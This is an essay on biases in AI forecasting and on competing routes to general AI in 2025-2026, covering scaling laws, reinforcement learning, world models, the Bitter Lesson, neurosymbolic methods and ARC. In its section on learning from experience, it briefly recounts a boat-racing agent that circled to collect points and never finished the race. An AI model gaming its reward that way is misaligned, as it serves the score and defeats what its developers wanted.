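The standard example of the planning fallacy comes from a 1994 paper by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. They asked students finishing their theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students estimated about 34 days and took about 56. In the same series of studies, people did not underestimate how long other people's tasks would take.

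Every student in the programme had to write a thesis, so their underestimates can't be explained by optimists choosing to write one. AI projects show the same pattern. Cyc, Lenat's collection of common-sense knowledge, took far more work than he had estimated. Some of the optimism about general AI probably comes from the same tendency to underestimate.

The planning fallacy can't explain all of this optimism, though. Futurists don't build AI, yet the dates they predicted in the AI Impacts collection were slightly earlier than those of researchers working on general AI. Selection explains this easily, since people who expect big changes are more likely to become futurists.

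The best evidence that researchers' optimism reflects expertise is that company leaders' forecasts over the past few years have been more accurate than most other people's. But people who always predict that general machine intelligence is near will also look well informed whenever progress speeds up. The field's founders were as close to the work as anyone in 1960, and their forecasts were too early.

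Surveying the same people more than once would give better evidence. If selection is the main cause, students who later go into general AI will predict early dates before they choose the field and change their predictions little afterwards. If expertise is the main cause, their predicted dates will become earlier after they have worked in the field, and their short-term forecasts will come true. If the planning fallacy is the main cause, people assigned to a project will be as over-optimistic about it as those who volunteered.

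### The monkey in the tree

In 1959 John McCarthy published "Programs with common sense", which proposed a program that would use everyday facts to work out, for example, how to get from a desk at home to the airport. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel commented that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He largely accepted the general aim, but he thought the gap between it and even this simple example was enormous, and he doubted that McCarthy had taken the first step towards closing it. *Foundations of scientific research* (2012) reprints the exchange.

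Bar-Hillel attributed this kind of optimism to what he called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, explains that calling something a first step assumes that a successful last step exists. Climbing a hill is no reason to think that you will reach the sky if you keep going. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

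The fallacy would also help explain why researchers favour their own camp. They see every small improvement in their own programs, and if they think of general AI as the end point of such improvements, each one feels like progress towards it. They see the other camps' improvements less often and in less detail.

Bar-Hillel applied the argument to translation, his own field. In 1960 he asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" must mean a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need a universal encyclopedia to do the same, and that the idea of giving it one was hardly worth discussing. He was right that the methods of 1960 were not enough. But language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, now translate the sentence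 correctly without anyone having written them an encyclopedia.

These models are the hardest case for the first-step objection. In 2019 the best of them could write a few passable paragraphs. By late 2026 their successors were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Developers had enlarged the models, added new kinds of training and given them tools, but they had never needed to start again with a different method. With the General Problem Solver, by contrast, a person had to write new definitions for each new subject, a sign that the program itself was not getting more general.

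As Bar-Hillel held, one early success is still poor evidence that the last step will succeed. A long run of successes by the same method, each on tasks that the previous version could not do, is much better evidence, though not proof. Dreyfus went further and claimed that there is no reason to think "that we are making progress towards AI". That claim now looks wrong, but his objection could still be right about the remaining gaps, such as storing new long-term memories, for which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

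### A program called UNDERSTAND

Researchers can also overrate a program by naming its parts after what they hope the parts will do. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought the General Problem Solver's name alone had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that the program should have been called the Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

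McDermott also made fun of researchers who find the faults in the first version of a program and then behave as if they had already written the second. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who recommended the paper to programmers 33 years later, thought this still happened, and not only in AI. This habit stops other people from working on the problem, because it sounds as if somebody has already solved it. McDermott admitted that he had made all these mistakes himself.

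The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she points out that after programs beat people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines announced that machines understood language better than people. Many of the programs had learned shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer on the test but not elsewhere.

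Companies now sell "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. To apply McDermott's test, one can call the steps G0034 and compare how many problems the model solves with and without them. Models solve far more mathematics and programming problems with the steps, so the benefit does not depend on the word "reasoning". Whether that word is accurate is a separate question, closer to Searle's argument than to any forecast. Mitchell's suspicion of test scores still applies, because a high score on a bar exam doesn't show that a model can run a law office.

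### Easy things, and having a body

The first-step fallacy and wishful mnemonics are two of four fallacies that Mitchell thinks lead researchers to expect general AI too soon. Another is the belief that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Herbert Simon claimed that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time you need to recognise your mother. This view suited symbolic AI researchers, whose programs reasoned about things that people had already perceived. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, thought that AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

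Researchers who believe that whatever their own method does well is the core of intelligence will think they are nearly finished. Mitchell's warning about this has held up better than her examples. She listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone among the hardest challenges for machines. Five years later, chatbots converse fluently, but robots still find it hard to walk through a crowd. One likely reason is that people have written down an enormous number of conversations, but there are few comparable records of how people move their limbs. How hard a task is for a machine evidently depends on the available data as well as on how much unconscious work the task takes people.

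The remaining fallacy Mitchell identifies is the assumption that intelligence is "all in the brain". Psychologists have found evidence that people's abstract concepts draw on seeing, moving and feeling. She infers that a machine without a body or anything like emotions may not be able to think as people do. She also criticises researchers who estimate the brain's computing power and then expect general AI when computers match it. For example, she cites Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. The largest networks at the time had billions of connections, compared with trillions in the brain.

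The largest networks now have about a trillion connections, perhaps a hundredth as many as a brain, and can summarise, translate and answer questions about most documents as well as an educated reader. Hinton's comparison with the brain therefore made the task look harder than it was. The networks also didn't need bodies, though Mitchell could fairly reply that they relied on the results of embodied experience, because they learned from text written by people with bodies. Her objection remains strongest for machines that have to do physical work, which many definitions of general AI leave out.

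All four fallacies are errors in arguments, so finding one removes a reason to believe a forecast but doesn't make the forecast false. When Mitchell wrote in 2021 that "the AI cycle of springs and winters is likely to continue", many of the arguments for rapid progress were as weak as she said, but rapid progress followed.

### Promises that raise money

Sociologists who study expectations treat promises about technology as forecasts that can also influence what happens. A confident promise can attract money, staff and favourable laws, which may then make the technology more likely to be developed. The Navy's publicity for the perceptron in 1958 was an early example in AI.

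Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that general AI is unusually well suited to hype. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check it now, and it can keep attracting investment for decades. Because the goal is vague, a company that promises general AI can change what it means by the term, whereas a company that promises better insulin has a hard time recovering if the insulin doesn't work.

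In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a single round, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest ever by a private technology company. The stated purpose was research on general AI. Investors in start-ups encourage founders to overpromise, because high expectations attract more investors. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". He thought their warnings of danger served the same purpose, by suggesting that only they could be trusted with something so powerful.

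The claim that funding changes the predicted dates is harder to support. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but supports this mainly with a list of predictions by company leaders, without comparing what they said before and after raising money. The theory also fits almost any date, since near dates create urgency and distant ones let forecasters avoid being held to account. A promise of general AI by 2027 is a poor example of deep hype, because anyone who has settled on a definition of general AI can check it then.

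Shane Legg's forecasts are some evidence against money as the main cause. In 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind and had a company to promote, he predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance by 2028. He seems to have started the company because of the forecast rather than the reverse, which is consistent with selection.

Suppose, however, that a founder would announce that general AI is near regardless of what they privately believed. The announcement is then not evidence for or against general AI being near. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of general AI within five years should still think so after hearing it. If the founder would make the announcement 90% of the time when general AI was that close and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the chance should rise slightly, to 39%. It should fall only if founders were more likely to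 make the announcement when general AI wasn't that close.

The sceptics have interests too. Fortune (May 2026) reports that Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li have each raised roughly $1 billion for companies that develop world models, systems that predict how an environment will change. LeCun says that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart". He said much the same before he had a company to fund, and he may be right, but his investors will do better if others agree with him. Academics whose methods have gone out of fashion also stand to gain if the fashionable one fails. So many forecasters have an interest in the outcome that excluding them all would leave few forecasts to consider.

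### A molecule and a prize

McDermott made fun of his colleagues, but he was proud that they were willing to try strange ideas, because he thought a field could not advance otherwise. Philosophers of science have since worked out when a field benefits if some people back the less promising approach.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographts or make guesses and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist a better chance. The chemists are all rational, so they all use X-rays, and they have still not found the structure.

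He then makes the story exact. In the simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. The first few people make a large difference and the later ones very little. If there are N chemists in all, and at most one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the first method is

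n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the two methods have a 60% and a 30% chance with unlimited workers.

| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner sets the best split | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Everyone wants a prize for the answer | 72 | 28 | 81% |

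The last row shows Kitcher's most surprising result, that a community of selfish chemists does far better than one of high-minded chemists who each simply pick the better method. If the members of the successful group have equal chances of getting the prize, a chemist has a reason to avoid the crowd. When all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to models has a chance of about 1.5%. People keep switching until it no longer improves their chances, and by then the community does nearly as well as it would under a perfect planner. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a similar argument to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

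Mistaken confidence, like ambition, can spread researchers across different approaches. In the example of the five equal approaches, newcomers divide evenly among the camps because their errors are random, although nobody intended this. If one approach were slightly better and everyone could see it, they would all join the same camp, as the chemists did. Kitcher lists perseverance, loyalty and personal investment among the traits that might help a community in this way. The few people who kept working on neural networks after 1970 had plenty of all three.

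The models are very simple, and their results may depend on that. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, whose work is described on Weisberg's page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the prize no longer reliably produces a good split when two of the assumptions are slightly weakened. Real scientists don't know exactly how many people are using each method or how likely each is to succeed.

The history of stomach ulcers shows what a field can lose by agreeing too soon. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an American specialist examined samples from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded nearly everyone to work on acid instead. He had used a stain that doesn't show the ulcer bacterium well. Some thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established that this bacterium causes most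 ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

A field needs researchers who are slow to give up on their approach but who do eventually give up. In computer models, simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments and learn from the results. If they all see every result, an unlucky early run can make the whole community abandon the better treatment. Stubborn scientists protect against this because they keep testing a treatment that looks worse. But if the scientists are very stubborn and see few of one another's results, they may never agree on the better treatment, even after a great many trials.

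### When one approach has most of the money

Kitcher's selfish chemists can also all stay with one method when a group of them would do better by switching. Suppose a method achieves almost nothing until it has a critical mass of people, and needs 30 to reach its full promise. Under his formula for this case, with the same two methods, a lone chemist who switches from X-rays to models has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody moves. If eight moved together, each would have slightly more than a 0.6% chance. Kitcher therefore thought it useful to have laboratory directors who can take their whole staff with them when they switch.

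LeCun and Li are in that position, and a billion dollars pays for many more than eight people. Castricato left a university to start a company, which is another way to assemble a group. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the investor Radical Ventures counts $15 billion behind new laboratories pursuing general intelligence. Some of these laboratories broke away from the leading companies, so not all of the money supports rival methods. The total is also very small compared with the trillions of dollars that, according to Fortune, investors are committing because they expect to make money from chatbots.

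Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs that the field was settling on deep learning too early. They sorted a large archive of AI papers by topic and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than those from universities and had more influence. The study also describes how an early advantage can reinforce itself. Deep learning took off partly because chips made for video games happened to suit it. Its success then attracted money for more data and better-suited chips, which left methods that needed other resources further behind.

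Since 2020 the leading approach has advanced much further than many of its critics expected, so concentrating on it looks less premature now than it did then. This is only weak evidence that the choice was right, because nobody can know what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money.

Researchers continue to work on rival approaches. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that by 2025 language models had overtaken the previous leading topics, reinforcement learning and deep learning, at three of the main machine learning conferences. At NeurIPS, the largest conference it covers, older subjects lost part of their share, but researchers still published many papers on them. In Kitcher's model, a method's chances depend on the number of people working on it, not their share of the field, so a small camp in a very large field may still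 have enough people.

This is less comforting if computing power is the scarce resource. Thirty people with a new idea might once have given it a fair trial on a university's computers. If the idea shows its advantages only at the scale of the largest language models, the trial could cost billions of dollars, which thirty people can't provide through persistence alone. Investors would also have to be optimistic, and their errors are less likely to be independent than those of the newcomers in the example, because the investors have all watched the same approach succeed.

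## The rival routes to general AI in 2025 and 2026

Language models have attracted most of the money, but some of the people who know them best doubt that they can become general AI. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public disagreement among several such experts at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Sam Altman of OpenAI wasn't there, but he had already said that AI was starting to pass human level.

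Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought present systems were "nowhere near" general AI. They still couldn't learn from a few examples or keep learning after training, and they needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta two months earlier, said that language models would never reach general AI and that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench".

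Hassabis takes a position between the two sides. In a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he said existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, and gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Those who are sure something is missing disagree about what it is. LeCun wants machines to learn from video, David Silver wants them to learn by trial and error without human examples, and Gary Marcus wants to bring back symbolic methods.

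### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, its developers start with random weights and train it on trillions of tokens, using backpropagation to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". You do the same for the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average them. This average is the loss:

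loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The case for expecting general AI from this training is that people have written down almost every kind of thinking, and one way to predict text better is to model what the text is about. For example, doing a sum helps to predict the number after the equals sign, and solving the crime helps to predict the culprit's name in the last chapter of a detective story.

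In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues found that the loss follows a power law. If C is the computation used in training,

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. The improvement is very small for the computation used, but it is predictable. A laboratory could train some small models, extrapolate from their losses, and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it. No earlier research camp could forecast the results of its next investment so precisely.

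The law predicts a model's loss but not its abilities, and small differences in loss can matter a great deal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of Pachocki's figures, which OpenAI measured on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. One likely reason this modest change matters is that many tokens are easy to predict, so later gains come disproportionately from the hard ones.

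### Answers that a program can check

A model that predicts text well can continue a wrong proof as fluently as a right one. The leading laboratories therefore add reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and adjusts itself according to the reward it gets. Since about 2024 they have relied heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.25. In one common method, training makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the tokens in the six failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining therefore has to come first, because a network with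 random weights would practically never write a correct proof by luck.

In December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how much this second stage adds. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports them in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability into one score.

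| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily with reinforcement learning, and they scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than all three but scored lower than o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the original index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

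The method works best on tasks such as coding, where a program can quickly check the answer, and less well on tasks such as business strategy, where it can't. As Transformer puts the objection, animals cope with open-ended situations in which no move is clearly right and it is hard to tell which action earned the reward, but language models still struggle with these. Amodei and Altman have staked their companies on such gaps closing as the models improve.

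### What "scaling" means now

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use loss to decide when to slow down. His figures cast doubt on the usual description of this camp's method as scaling, which means adding computation, data and weights while keeping the method broadly the same.

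Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of the 2026 models used less than five times as much. Under the 2020 power law, five times the computation lowers the loss by only 8%. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, many models far better than GPT-4 were trained without vastly more computation.

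Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, three years of improvement have the same effect as using 27 times as much computation.

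Much of the gain credited to "algorithms" here comes from better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text was equivalent to 12 times the computation, and newer recipes to only 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year, which is well below the other estimates.

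The small scale of the experiment may explain the shortfall. Some improvements help more as computation increases, according to figures quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from its predecessor was equivalent to having about 6 times as much computation in runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much in runs of 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which Google introduced it in 2017 gives about 91 times. So it makes little sense to ask how much of the progress came from scale and how much from ideas, since a good idea may be worth little without enough computation.

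Finding the ideas also takes computation. Kaplan still thinks computation may be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies testing many recipes before they commit to a long training run, and cites as a warning Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any model before it but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

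The link between pretraining loss and ability is unstable. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 adds that growth in the ability index did not speed up nearly as much.

LeCun has said many times that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes it. GPT-4.5 supports him if "just" means bigger pretraining runs and nothing else, but the laboratories went on to make other changes. To call their whole route a dead end, he has to hold that no series of further changes to language models will be enough, and evidence about pretraining alone can't establish that.

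Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build the 2012 ImageNet network and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks that models generalise much worse than people do and that fixing this requires a new principle of learning. Investors have given his company, Safe Superintelligence, about $3 billion to look for one, though it has no product to sell. The large laboratories are hedging too. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

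### Predicting the gist of a scene

LeCun's main complaint is that language models learn from language. He said at Davos that "language is easy" and the physical world is hard, and that this is why AI can pass the bar exam but nobody has a domestic robot. He thinks a machine needs a world model so that it can predict what would happen if it acted differently.

He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as a large language model gets from all the text its developers can find. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he made the same comparison in Paris in July. But children born blind get very little of this data and still learn to talk, reason and understand the world. So the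 quantity of visual experience can't be what makes people intelligent, though touch and movement might still be essential.

His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It learns from video in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the visible part of a clip into a list of numbers, called a representation. A second encoder does the same for a part that the first cannot see.
2. A predictor guesses the second list from the first.
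3. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the guess and the real second list.

A system that predicts raw pixels has to predict how each leaf on a windy tree will move. That is impossible, so its best prediction is a blurred average. A JEPA's representation can leave out the leaves and keep a car coming round the corner.

The encoders could give the same list for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, avoids this by making the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first. Training adjusts the second encoder only through the first.

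V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effect of an arm's movements. To plan, this version turns a picture of the goal into a representation and predicts where many different sequences of movements would lead. It makes the first movement of the sequence that ends closest to the goal, then plans again. It picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

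This is the camp's best evidence, because 62 hours is very little robot experience. But the tasks were short and simple, and nobody has shown that the same planning works for a month-long project. Other companies in the camp generate video instead of abstract representations, with results that are still limited. Oliver Cameron, who runs one of them, Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that present world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to the 2019 language model. They need far more data, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is scarce, so some start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

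Language models may also develop world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. LeCun therefore can't infer from the way language models learn that they lack world models. But good predictions don't prove that a language model has a good world model, because a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible streets.

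LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and is building world models for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money.

### The Bitter Lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". It argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher,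 but then progress stalls and somebody with a simpler method and a bigger computer overtakes it. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

Supporters of language models have quoted the essay ever since. These models use a general method, prediction, with an enormous amount of computation and no built-in grammar rules or encyclopedias.

Sutton himself reads his lesson as an argument against language models. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because experience doesn't run out as human text does. His essay supports this reading, since he ends it by calling for machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

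So a camp and its critics cite the same two pages against each other, and both read them fairly. The lesson is about the long run and gives no dates, so it can't settle which method will reach general AI first. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has also made the methods harder to separate, since a model that finds a proof nobody wrote down has learned from its own experience. Patel and Han's results fit neither reading well. If most of the efficiency gains in pretraining came from choosing better text, then human judgement about which text to train on has been more useful than the lesson suggests.

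The lesson is also based largely on methods that succeeded. Extra computation did little for the General Problem Solver, whose search became hopeless after a few dozen steps however fast the machine was. More computation helps only if a method can use it well, and researchers often have to try a method to find out whether it can.

### Learning from experience alone

Sutton's alternative is a machine that acts, sees what happens and improves its own predictions, with no human examples to copy. The central method is temporal-difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s. The machine keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After every step, it corrects the old estimate using the new one:

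V(old) ← V(old) + α [r + γV(new) − V(old)]

Here r is any reward received on the way, α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a machine is playing a game in which winning is worth 1 and losing 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. It values its current position at 0.5. It moves, its opponent replies, and it values the new position at 0.8. Nobody has won yet, so r = 0. The difference is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the estimate for the first position rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53. If the machine then wins on its next move, the estimate of 0.8 rises to 0.82. The machine has thus learned something about the first position before the game ends, and over many games the effect of winning spreads back to earlier positions. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine signals in the brain behave much like the difference in brackets.

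David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. The best evidence for his approach is AlphaZero, which his team presented in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. The same algorithm mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. In April 2026 Silver raised over $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, where he wants "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm" to flourish. The company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

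AlphaZero's chess training took about 44 million games. This is easy for a computer, which can play thousands of games at once and calculate the exact result of every move. A single robot practising a one-minute household task would need 84 years of non-stop work to make as many attempts. The real world has no perfect simulator, so Silver's plan needs either much more efficient learning or a good world model to practise in. It may therefore depend on the success of LeCun's plan.

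The world also doesn't supply a score for a machine to learn from, so people have to choose one, and it may not capture what they want. When OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, it drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" because the first powerful systems learned from human writing, which gave them something close to normal human values. If he is right, a machine that learned only from experience would be harder to make safe, but not necessarily less capable.

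### Networks with symbols

Some researchers think the Bitter Lesson is wrong about knowledge. Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for it since long before language models existed. He argues that networks learn patterns near their training examples and become unreliable further away, whereas a rule such as "x + 0 = x" holds for every x. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall.

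A test that Apple researchers published in June 2025 seemed to support him. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs and failed almost completely at ten, which takes 1,023 moves, even though the same short rule works for any number of discs. Critics replied that the researchers had made the models write out every move, and that the models could easily write a program that solves the puzzle.

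The critics partly concede Marcus's point. A language model that writes and runs a program uses a neural network to come up with ideas and symbols to do the exact work, and Marcus has said that such systems vindicate him. That seems fair, but the laboratories built them by giving a language model access to an ordinary computer, without having to design a new kind of machine. That is much less than you would expect from a neurosymbolic research programme.

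Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, argues that a language model will never come up with a truly new concept. He compares it to a net and says that however densely you weave it, "there are always some small holes in it". He wants to add a graph of concepts that the system can change while it works, as he believes people do. His company raised $13.5 million in March, about a seventy-fifth of what Silver and LeCun each have.

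Unreasonable Labs says that when asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, its system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got an answer that looked similar to them. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new concept. It is hard to devise a test that would show a machine had gone beyond everything in its training data, and until someone does, Cao's claim is difficult to support or refute.

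In 2019 François Chollet, the creator of a popular programming library for neural networks, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles called ARC to test for it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorised answers help little.

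Chollet's preferred method is program search. The solver looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the new grid. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are 10^20 programs of ten steps, which is the long-known problem of combinatorial explosion. If a neural network narrows each step to the three most promising operations, only 59,049 programs remain. In 2025 Chollet co-founded the company Ndea to build general AI this way.

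For five years, results on the puzzles supported Chollet's view. GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved about 5% of them. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. In March 2025 he released a harder set. Language models at the time scored in the low single digits on it, but by the end of the year the best had passed 50%. If Chollet is right about how the models solve the puzzles, his account of intelligence has held up better than his doubts about language models.

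### What AI researchers told AAAI

A widely quoted survey, which AAAI (2025) ran for a panel on the future of AI research, seems to show that most experts side with the critics. AAAI asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general AI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America.

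The wording of the question matters more than the percentage. TechSpot described the result as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could also cover reinforcement learning, tools, and everything else laboratories were already doing. Someone who thought pretraining alone would fail and someone who thought the whole field was on the wrong track would both have answered "unlikely". Hassabis, who leads one of the largest efforts to build such models, might have found it hard to choose an answer.

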